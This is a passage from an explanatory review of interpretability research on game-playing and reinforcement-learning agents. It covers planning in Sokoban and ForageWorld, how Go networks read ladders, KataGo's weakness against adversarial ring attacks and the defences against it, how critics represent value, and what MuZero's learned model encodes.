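The network generates candidate routes and selects among them, but it mostly selects whichever route connects first, and a route's length matters only because it affects how soon the route connects. This is search in a loose sense, and it goes well beyond the look-ahead found in Leela, where nobody has located a mechanism for choosing between lines. Bush and colleagues also saw the network change which target it planned to push a box to, so its plans cover more than single routes. But the competition between channels that Taufeeque and colleagues traced chooses between routes for one box. A stricter test would check whether the network also compares complete solutions, including which box goes to which target and in what order.

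How the agent orders the boxes remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps, and the path channels do not account for when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Pruning at walls also cannot by itself explain the corridor example, where the box had a clear path but the agent would be shut out. Another gap is that 21 channels still have no label.

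### Planning in a more open world

A Sokoban player sees the whole board and mistakes are punished severely, so the game may be unusually good at producing agents that plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), largely from Harvard's Kempner Institute, applies methods from the study of animal behaviour to agents in a less tidy environment, a 96 × 96 grid called ForageWorld. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food patches run out and refill slowly, and each new life begins in an unfamiliar arena.

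The agents were model-free recurrent networks with 512 memory units. They first explored in loops around their starting point and later travelled directly between patches they had found. A statistical model of these choices showed that the agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and avoided those where they had met more predators. A linear decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its memory units better than chance. In an article about the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning and stress that the agents were not explicitly trained to plan.

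Part of the training did require something close to this representation, because the agents also had to report their current position relative to where they had started. When the researchers removed this task, the decoder no longer did better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Reward alone had not produced the representation in these agents, although it had in Sokoban.

Predicting where an agent will be is also weaker evidence of planning than reading its plan, since an agent that follows habitual routes is fairly predictable even if it decides each step as it comes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues base their conclusion on decoding and behaviour, and did not change the predicted position to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. The decoder does not reveal alternatives that the agent considered and rejected. ForageWorld agents clearly use memory to choose where to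 go, but the evidence that they plan their routes lacks the kind of interventions that made the case for planning convincing in Sokoban.

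## How Go networks read ladders and misjudge circular groups

Most Go networks are convolutional, like the Sokoban agent, so information crosses the board a few points at a time. This matters more in Go, because whether a stone survives can depend on stones on the far side of a 19 × 19 board.

The players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent cannot fill either one while the other is open. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both do. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

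### Predicting what a commentator will mention

McGrath and colleagues could probe for chess concepts because programmers had written formulas for them. Many Go terms have no agreed formula, so Tomlin, He and Klein used human commentary in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022). They collected 9,524 full-size games with about 458,000 comments that volunteers had written for weaker players. They then trained linear probes on every layer of two networks to predict whether the comment on a position contained each of 30 common Go terms.

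One network learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at a good amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned by self-play and is far stronger. The score is the chance that, given a random position whose comment uses the term and another whose comment does not, a probe ranks the first higher. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
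| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | move that keeps two groups apart | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, despite their different training. The self-play network did slightly better on most terms, even though only the imitation network receives information about liberties in its input.

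Tomlin and colleagues also wrote simple rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. Probes for these patterns scored 0.96 and 0.98 on average. They did best in early layers, while probes for the commentators' terms did best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers hold abstractions like those in human commentary.

Some of the commentary probes' success may come from simpler cues. Pincers mostly occur in the opening, so a probe could do well on that word by detecting how empty the board is. The word "opponents", which Tomlin and colleagues included as a control, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly every Go term. Tomlin and colleagues also did not test whether either network uses the information the probes found.

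*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a small trained adapter that feeds activations from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, into a language model, which then predicts human players' moves. A language model with 14 billion weights matched 50% of strong amateurs' moves this way, compared with 39% when it received KataGo's preferred moves as text. The activations therefore contain useful information that a list of good moves leaves out, though the result does not show what that information is.

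### Channels that keep their meaning

Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (not to be confused with Leela Chess Zero), receives only the recent board positions and whose turn it is. KataGo also receives hand-written features, including one that marks stones an opponent can catch in a ladder, so Leela Zero is better for studying how a network computes such features on its own. Its largest network has 40 blocks of layers, 256 channels and about 47 million weights.

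Each block adds its output to the residual stream, the running total from the blocks before it. Researchers applied the logit lens to the stream after every block. The moves the network would finally prefer stood out after about ten blocks, but the lens's full output did not closely resemble the final policy until after block 30. Many channels kept the same role through many blocks. Some recorded where each player's stones were, and channel 166 looked like a rough map of good moves from the first block to the last.

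Passing isn't a move at any point on the board, so a map of the board has no natural place for it. The researchers read the policy head's weights and found that the network shifts one copy of its move map down by a row, which leaves the top row free for information about passing. They also predicted from the weights that high activations in the third row from the bottom would make the network slightly more likely to pass. To test this, they built a position with attractive moves in that row and rotated it to get three equivalent positions. The network was two to three times as likely to pass in the original position as in the rotated ones. Few interpretability studies have predicted an odd behaviour from the weights and then found it.

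The value head reads the other global quantity, the chance of winning, from checkerboard patterns. One set of points carries evidence that the player to move will win, and another set, offset by one column, carries evidence against it. Checkerboard patterns are also a familiar artefact of image networks, where researchers usually attribute them to layers that skip or pool pixels. Leela Zero has no such layers, so the origin of its checkerboards is unknown.

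### One channel for ladders

In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty. The defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, the attacker takes one away again, and the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the group. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on the path, the group connects to it and escapes. Beginners learn to read ladders quickly, but ladders have long been difficult for Go programs.

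The researchers made 50 pairs of boards, each with the same ladder with and without a breaker. Without one, Leela Zero's policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%, and with one 3.4%. They then patched activations from the breaker board into the run on the other board and measured how much of the gap this closed:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

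Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks replaced only 1,805 numbers but had an effect of 79.9%, which corresponds to a fall from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most influential channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%.

The judgement also forms about as early as possible. Information travels at most two points per block in each direction, so on one of the example boards, information about the breaker could not reach the ladder move before the fourth block. By that block, channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards.

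When the researchers moved one stone so that no ladder remained, the policy changed completely, but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel seems to register a defending stone along a certain diagonal, and other parts of the network must detect the ladder that the stone would break. This looks more like checking for an obstacle than playing out the chase move by move.

The account covers only ladders that ran in one direction, had one of two starting lengths, and met a single stone. Ladders in the other three directions appear to have their own early channels, since a convolutional network's architecture doesn't make it treat rotated boards alike. It is also unclear how channel 118 gets its information. The researchers found 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to it, but together these accounted for only 31.5% of the gap between the boards.

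### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After they blocked this with a hard rule and trained again, the new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it.

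Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows the adversary's win rates against KataGo without the hard rule, by the number of visits (simulations in KataGo's tree search) per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

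KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits a move can take over an hour. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only because KataGo has a specific weakness that is simple enough for people to exploit too. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

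KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often did not indicate a loss until one move before the adversary captured the ring. Search offers limited protection because it relies on the same network to evaluate positions, so it has to look far enough ahead to reach ones where the network can easily detect the danger.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the misjudgement by comparing KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one with the ring broken. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A later KataGo network, which had trained on circular positions, differed from the original in the same channels and in a similar way. These channels are therefore good candidates for the source of the error. Nobody has shown this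 by patching them, as the researchers did with channel 118 in Leela Zero, and what the KataGo channels compute is unknown.

### Counting liberties around a loop

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation. Because convolutions work locally, a natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, the total it passes to its neighbour $j$ could be

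$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones connected to $i$. Take three stones in a row on an empty board. The left stone passes on 3, the middle one adds its 2 and passes on 5, and the right one adds its own 3 and arrives at 8, which is correct. The method works for any group that branches without closing on itself.

In a ring, the totals return to where they started, and the same liberties get counted again. Suppose a ring has three liberties. Once the totals have gone round in both directions, a stone with no liberty of its own will have a total of six, and after another lap, twelve. A group close to capture would then look safe. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and the network encounters them constantly.

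Wu's best evidence is that KataGo evaluates a position correctly once it is edited so that the surrounding group no longer links back to itself, even if the group inside is still trapped. Wu also found that three other networks, trained independently of KataGo, misjudge circular groups in the same way. The networks might be miscounting eyes instead of liberties. Two eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it, so counting part of an eye twice around a loop could explain a network's high confidence that the group is safe. Both explanations predict specific activations, but nobody has looked for them.

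Another part of the hypothesis is that large rings are rare. Wu estimated that rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for training to replace a method that works everywhere else. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data together were the main reason for the flaw.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the role of convolutions by training a Go player with a vision transformer, in which any point can exchange information with any other in a single layer. The player learned only from its own games, so it could not have inherited the flaw from a convolutional network. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, reports that the player won two of three games against professionals, though it won the last one after its opponent agreed to avoid an opening pattern the network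 handles badly.

The transformer was still vulnerable. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a further-trained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer even misjudged rings on 11 × 11 boards. Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the weakness. KataGo may still miscount in the way Wu describes, and a transformer could learn a similar method of passing totals between neighbours, because it can attend mainly to nearby points.

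Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as the likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 of the adversary's games, the attack probability was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. The architecture therefore made a large difference, but the convolutional network had the weakness without any self-play, which suggests that the cause is the rarity of rings in ordinary games, whether human or self-play. The mixed network also recognised more ladders, 80.01% against 59.15%. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and a network can look safer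 than it is when tested only against an old one.

### Defences and the gift attack

If KataGo misjudges circular groups because they are rare in its training data, more examples should help. From December 2022, its training run started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with circular groups, a share later raised to a few tenths of a percent. Predictions improved within two months, and the original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. But when researchers resumed the adversary's training against the defended networks, it learned variants of its attack that worked.

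Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary over nine rounds. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, which was its opponent in 18% of the training games, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table gives the win rates of attacks trained against each defended network.

| Defended network | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
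|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Circular group | 65,536 | 42% |

More search still helps. According to *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research, the win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits.

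After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already played. The new attacks differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human defender. The rarity of rings can explain why the networks never learned about them in ordinary training, but not why they generalised so poorly after seeing many. They seem to have learned particular kinds of ring without learning that a ring is one group with one set of liberties.

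The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back. But the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids, and the delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring. KataGo receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, yet its raw predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The shape is common in real games and almost always harmless, so the network has probably learned to treat it as safe without checking for the exception. If so, the gift and ring attacks both exploit rules of thumb that nearly always work, although the computations involved must be different.

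KataGo is still being trained, and the release notes for version 1.16.5 invite users to donate computing time. The project has also released a network based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the network misreads complicated fights less often. There appears to be no published test of it on circular groups, and the transformer of Tseng and colleagues was vulnerable to them, so the new design may not fix this weakness. In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo also beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, apparently without exploiting circular groups.

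### Explaining a value by combinations of stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, tried to express KataGo's judgement of a position as a sum of effects from small sets of stones. They chose ten stones on a board, five of each colour, and computed the value network's output for all 1,024 ways of keeping some and removing the rest. With $v$ as the log-odds that White wins, the effect of a set $S$ is

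$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

where $x_T$ is the board with only the stones in $T$ kept from the chosen ten. For two stones, this is the value with both, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither. If those values are 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the pair adds 0.5 beyond what its members contribute separately. Zhou and colleagues combined these effects, which require every stone in the set, with others that require any one of them.

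About 100 to 250 such effects were enough to explain the output for one position. To make the results easier to study, the researchers measured the contributions of stone combinations that recur in many of these effects and showed them to professional players. Some contributions matched human judgement, such as the low value of a white stone whose neighbours already served the same purpose. Others puzzled the professionals. In one position, a set of three stones favoured White, while another set containing two of the same stones favoured Black.

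The puzzling cases may reflect knowledge that humans lack, but they may also come from the method. Removing stones produces boards unlike those in real games, and KataGo's output levels off when one side has many more stones. Zhou and colleagues corrected for the levelling off before calculating the effects, so the explanation describes an adjusted score. The close match to the network's output is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with enough terms the formula can reproduce any function of ten stones exactly. Zhou and colleagues did find that relatively few of the terms matter.

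The method is also poorly suited to KataGo's best-known mistake, misjudging circular groups. A ring exists only if all of its stones are present, so its effect would belong to a very large set of stones. Analysing a ring of 30 stones would require over a billion altered boards. Zhou and colleagues deliberately favoured small sets because people can learn from them more easily.

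## Value functions and learned dynamics models

Most of the networks described so far output both a policy and a value, and researchers have mainly studied the policy. Estimating value requires different information from choosing an action, and the estimate is harder to explain. Some agents, such as MuZero, also learn a model that predicts rewards and values several moves ahead, and researchers have tried to find out how much information about the world such a model contains.

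### What a critic must represent

Suppose two straight corridors each have a reward of 1 at the exit, which is 3 steps away in one and 8 in the other, and the discount is 0.9 per step. The best action is the same in both, so the actor can treat them alike, but the critic has to distinguish them because their values are $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$.

The critic can sometimes ignore a difference between states that changes which action the actor should take. For example, a state with the exit three steps to the left has the same value as one with the exit three steps to the right, but the two require opposite moves.

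Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difference in trained agents. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared most of their layers with agents that had two separate networks. Their main tests used Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and each agent trained on 200 levels of one game. They measured mutual information:

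$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This is zero if $X$ provides no information about $Y$, and it grows as $X$ becomes more informative. Below, $Z$ is the representation that the actor or critic head receives, and $Z'$ is the same representation one step later. The percentages compare the separate networks with a shared one, for agents trained with the PPO algorithm.

| Information about | Measure | Separate actor | Separate critic |
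|---|---|---|---|
| The return that followed | $I(Z;V)$ | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level this is | $I(Z;L)$ | −20% | +35% |
| The action taken between two steps | $I((Z,Z');A)$ | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | $I(Z;Z')$ | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an invented agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and the current state gives no information about the next part. An ideal critic needs a state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left. That number falls by one at each step, so the critic's current state is a strong clue to its next one. A policy that received only the critic's states could not tell good parts from bad ones. It would do best to reject everything, because accepting a defective part ends the episode.

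Values differ between levels more than good actions do, so a critic benefits from recognising the level, but an actor that recognises it may memorise what to do in each training level. Garcin and colleagues prove that the less information an actor's representation contains about the level, the smaller the possible gap between its scores on training levels and on new ones. In their experiments, separate actor and critic networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many weights.

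The training schedule may partly explain the size of some of these differences. In Procgen, the separate critic made nine passes over each batch of data and the separate actor made one, while the shared network made three. More passes give a network more chances to memorise levels. However, Garcin and colleagues report the same specialisation in continuous control tasks, where the actor and critic each made one pass.

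The 37% rise in the actor's value information is surprising, because nothing trained the separate actor to predict value. It rose because the screens the agent saw contained more of this information. The separate actor captured 90.1% of what was available, about the same share as the shared network's 89.3%. Garcin and colleagues think the critic causes the change in screens, because its estimates determine which actions training reinforces and can therefore draw the agent towards situations where value is easier to predict. Better play could also have this effect, because a stronger player sees different screens. But a further experiment supports their explanation. When they added a training objective that made the critic separate states by value, the screens usually contained more value information even though the agents generally played worse.

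Like a probe, mutual information shows what a representation contains, and the head may not use all of it.

### One number with many causes

A critic's estimate is easy to plot over time but hard to explain, because everything that affects future reward is combined into one number. If an enemy appears just as the agent gets closer to the exit, the two effects may cancel out and leave the estimate unchanged.

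The estimate also depends on the agent's current policy. If the agent left the short corridor through a side door half the time and never came back, the value at the start would be 0.36 instead of 0.73, even though the corridor hadn't changed. When attribution assigns a negative share of the CoinRun agent's value estimate to a buzzsaw, part of the reason may be that the agent jumps badly.

Bootstrapping adds a further difficulty, because the critic's training target for each state includes its own discounted estimate for the next one. Suppose the critic wrongly values the square just before the exit at 0.5 instead of 0.9. The target for the square before that is then 0.45 instead of 0.81, and the target for the one before that is 0.41 instead of 0.73. Someone looking for the feature that lowered the estimate three steps from the exit would find nothing wrong there, because the mistake is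 two squares further on. More experience at the exit will correct such errors, but they can persist in places the agent rarely visits.

### Reading a critic by editing the world

One way to separate the causes is to change one thing in a state and see how the critic's estimate changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this for a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. Its reward also rises or falls by 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. The agent receives the state as symbols rather than pixels, so the researchers could remove a diamond or a tool without altering anything else.

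For each rule of the game, the researchers wrote down how a critic that had learned the rule should rank several versions of a state. They then counted how often the trained critic's ranking matched, using states from 10,000 episodes.

| Rule | Ranking tested | States that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe | Diamond with pickaxe above the other three combinations | 96% of 3,483 |
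| Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe | Iron with pickaxe above the other three combinations | 88% of 6,567 |
| Only ripe plants are edible | Ripe above unripe | 99% of 1,883 |
| Drinking helps most when health and water are low | Visible water adds most in that case | 82% of 9,473 |
| Eating helps most when health and food are low | Visible cows add most in that case | 83% of 9,692 |

The critic also used the inventory to estimate how much reward was left. The agent has no memory, but a full inventory is a sign that it has already collected most achievements. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of an early and a late state from the same episode. In 89% of episodes, the critic's estimate for both states was lower with the late inventory than with the early one.

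This can hide other things the critic has learned. Naderi and colleagues note that the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same state without the pickaxe, even though mining stone requires a pickaxe. Stone is so common that being able to mine it adds little to the estimate, while the extra item lowers it. The critic may therefore have learned the rule even if it ranks the states in the wrong order.

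The estimates also help explain why 69% of the episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. The agent gets no penalty for dying in lava, but it loses 0.1 reward for each point of health lost and gains 0.1 for each point regained. With the discount factor of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it 20 steps later gives a total discounted reward of $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20} = -0.018$. Staying alive can therefore have a negative value once few achievements remain, and the critic's estimate was negative just before 72% of the lava deaths. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

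### What the edits can prove

Since nothing else changes, these edits show that the critic's estimate depends on the edited object, but they are weaker evidence that it has learned a rule. If a diamond always added 0.3 to the estimate and an iron pickaxe always added 0.2, regardless of the other, the state with both would still rank highest. The critic would then pass the diamond test without connecting the two. The inventory results are some evidence against this explanation, since extra items usually lowered the estimate, but the swaps changed all 12 inventory entries together and so did not isolate the iron pickaxe's effect. A better test is whether a diamond adds more when the agent has the pickaxe. The water and food tests make this kind of comparison, so they are better evidence that the critic combines facts about the state.

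The diamond and iron tests also used only states from just before the agent first collected the item. So they show that the critic responds to a diamond within reach, but not that it can compute how to reach a distant one. All the main results come from a single training run.

Whether any of this amounts to a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. In training, the Crafter agent got the reward for a diamond only when it had an iron pickaxe, so a critic that had only learned which combinations come before a reward would also pass the test, without predicting the next state.

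*General agents contain world models* (2025) sets a stricter standard by proving that if an agent can reliably achieve a large enough set of different goals, its policy contains enough information to simulate the environment. It also gives a procedure for extracting that information. The proof doesn't cover the Crafter agent, which was trained on a single fixed reward. Naderi and colleagues also changed only the network's input and read only its output, without looking for the rules in its activations or testing whether the actor uses them.

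### How MuZero predicts

MuZero has an explicit model, so researchers know where to look for its predictions. AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to know what position follows each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a network that learns to make the predictions the search needs. It consists of three functions:

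$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state $s^0$, a set of internal numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action and outputs the expected reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search examines a line of three moves by applying $h$ once and $g$ three times, without observing the game again. Researchers call this repeated application of $g$ unrolling.

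In training, the network starts from a recorded position, unrolls the next five recorded actions ($K = 5$), and minimises

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The loss compares the predictions with the actual reward $u$, a value target $z$ and the search's visit shares $\pi$. In board games, $z$ is the final result. In Atari games, it is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's value estimate for the state that follows, so the target is again bootstrapped.

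MuZero's training loss does not compare its latent states with the real board or screen, so a latent state can encode the position in any form, or omit parts of it, as long as the model's predictions are accurate. Trained this way, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when such a model is good enough. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which computes a state's value from the next reward and the value of the next state:

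$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

The expectation is over the actions that the policy $\pi$ might take and the states that might follow. A model is value equivalent to the real environment for a given set of policies and value functions if both produce the same update for every policy and function in the set.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and their values are 1 and 0. A model that always predicts a third state C, with value 0.5, gives the same update, even though the action never leads to C. If a second function gives A and B the value 1 and C the value 0, the updates differ, because the real one uses 1 and the model's uses 0. Adding policies and functions therefore rules out more models, until only the true one is left. Grimm and colleagues show that this can take as many independent functions as there are states,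 which is impractical in a game like chess.

MuZero may also merge two different states if its predictions for them agree, both now and after any sequence of actions. It could give the same latent state to two corridors that differ only in their wallpaper, but not to the corridors of 3 and 8 steps, because their values differ. The loss allows merging but doesn't require it, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which details it keeps.

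*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model draws its next state at random, losses like MuZero's penalise variation in the predicted values. A model that understates the role of chance can then have a lower loss than the correct one. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function is deterministic.

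### The shape of MuZero's latent space

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil et al., 2021) examines how MuZero arranges its latent states in MountainCar, a task simple enough to visualize. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can get over the hill. Position and velocity describe the real state. The paper projects MuZero's four-dimensional latent states onto three dimensions.

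The grid of positions and velocities was still recognisable in the latent space, although bent and stretched. Some neighbouring states on the grid were far apart in the latent space because the car needs many moves to get from one to the other. MuZero had therefore learned much of the structure of the task from reward alone. But in MountainCar, states a few moves apart also tend to have similar values, so the picture cannot show whether the network arranges states by how the car moves or by their value.

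De Vries and colleagues also computed the latent states for one successful drive in two ways. One way was to pass every real observation through the representation function. The other was to pass only the first observation through it and then apply the dynamics function repeatedly. The two resulting paths should describe the same states, but they ran through different regions of the latent space. A probe trained on latent states from real observations may therefore fail on those the dynamics function predicts during search.

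Adding a loss that pulled the two paths together helped agents learn MountainCar faster, but did not help in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The mismatch also did less harm than one would expect from the pictures, since all the MountainCar agents still solved the task when they received a real observation only every ten steps.

### Evaluating unfamiliar plans

A search is useful if it can find a better plan than the agent's usual one, which requires a model that evaluates unfamiliar plans correctly. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this in CartPole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, with 20 to 30 agents for each. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real rewards $r$ with the model's predictions $\hat r$:

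$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones, even within the number of steps used in training. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. The error was also larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the same agent's later, better policies. Planning with such a model may therefore miss a better plan even when the search reaches it.

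He and colleagues then ran the search on the learned model without the policy head's suggestions, so that it treated all actions as equally promising. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value estimates at the end of each line with random play inside the model. This unguided search worked to some degree in CartPole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy's suggestions, planning improved on the policy alone in CartPole and Lunar Lander, though far less than planning with the real rules did. It brought no improvement in Breakout.

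In AlphaZero, the policy head saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the learned model is more accurate. In CartPole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's prediction errors were smaller on lines searched with the policy's guidance than on lines searched without it.

MuZero's learned model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to compute policies and values, much as extra computation helps the model-free Sokoban agent, and less by discovering new plans. This is still speculation. With its value estimates restored, the full MuZero agent played substantially better with search than without it in all three environments, so search was useful even with a flawed model.

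### Decoding imagined boards

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, turned latent states back into pictures. They trained small MuZero agents on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, each with a decoder that had to reconstruct the board or screen from the latent state. The total loss was

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

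The consistency loss pulls imagined latent states towards those computed from real observations. Guei and colleagues used the decoder loss in all five games and the consistency loss only in the Atari games.

These additions limit what the decoded screens can show about standard MuZero. A network trained to redraw the corridor has to encode its wallpaper, which a standard network can leave out. In most of the games, the agents played about as well as versions without the decoder, but their latent states could still differ. In Breakout, adding the consistency loss made the decoded screens markedly clearer, so the extra losses affect what the decoder can recover. Training a decoder on a standard network after freezing its weights would avoid this problem.

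In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate after a few imagined moves and blurry after 20. The decoded Atari images were worse, especially for small moving objects. The Breakout decoder did not reproduce the ball even without unrolling. Guei and colleagues suggest that visually simple games are easier to model, though the board game networks also differed in their training settings.

In Gomoku, the search sometimes reached impossible positions, with a stone on an occupied point or moves played after the game had ended. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, perhaps because the decoder had no real examples of them to learn from. Yet the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The latent state evidently kept the game's result, which is all that value equivalence requires, even when the decoder could no longer recover the board.

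Guei and colleagues also looked at why MuZero plays well despite these errors. Its search averages the values of many imagined states. In Go, some of these estimates were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than the individual values. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

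Averaging helps only if the errors differ in direction. In Pong they were mostly in the same direction, so averaging made little difference. The agent still played almost perfectly because the game is easy. KataGo's overconfidence about circular groups is also a consistent error, which may be one reason it persists through millions of simulations.

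## Memory in navigation agents and decision transformers

MuZero's model predicts what comes next, but many tasks also require an agent to remember what has happened. In a maze, for example, an agent may need to remember which of two identical-looking junctions it has already explored. Agents usually carry such information in one of two ways.

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a fixed set of numbers that it updates at every step from the previous state and the new observation:

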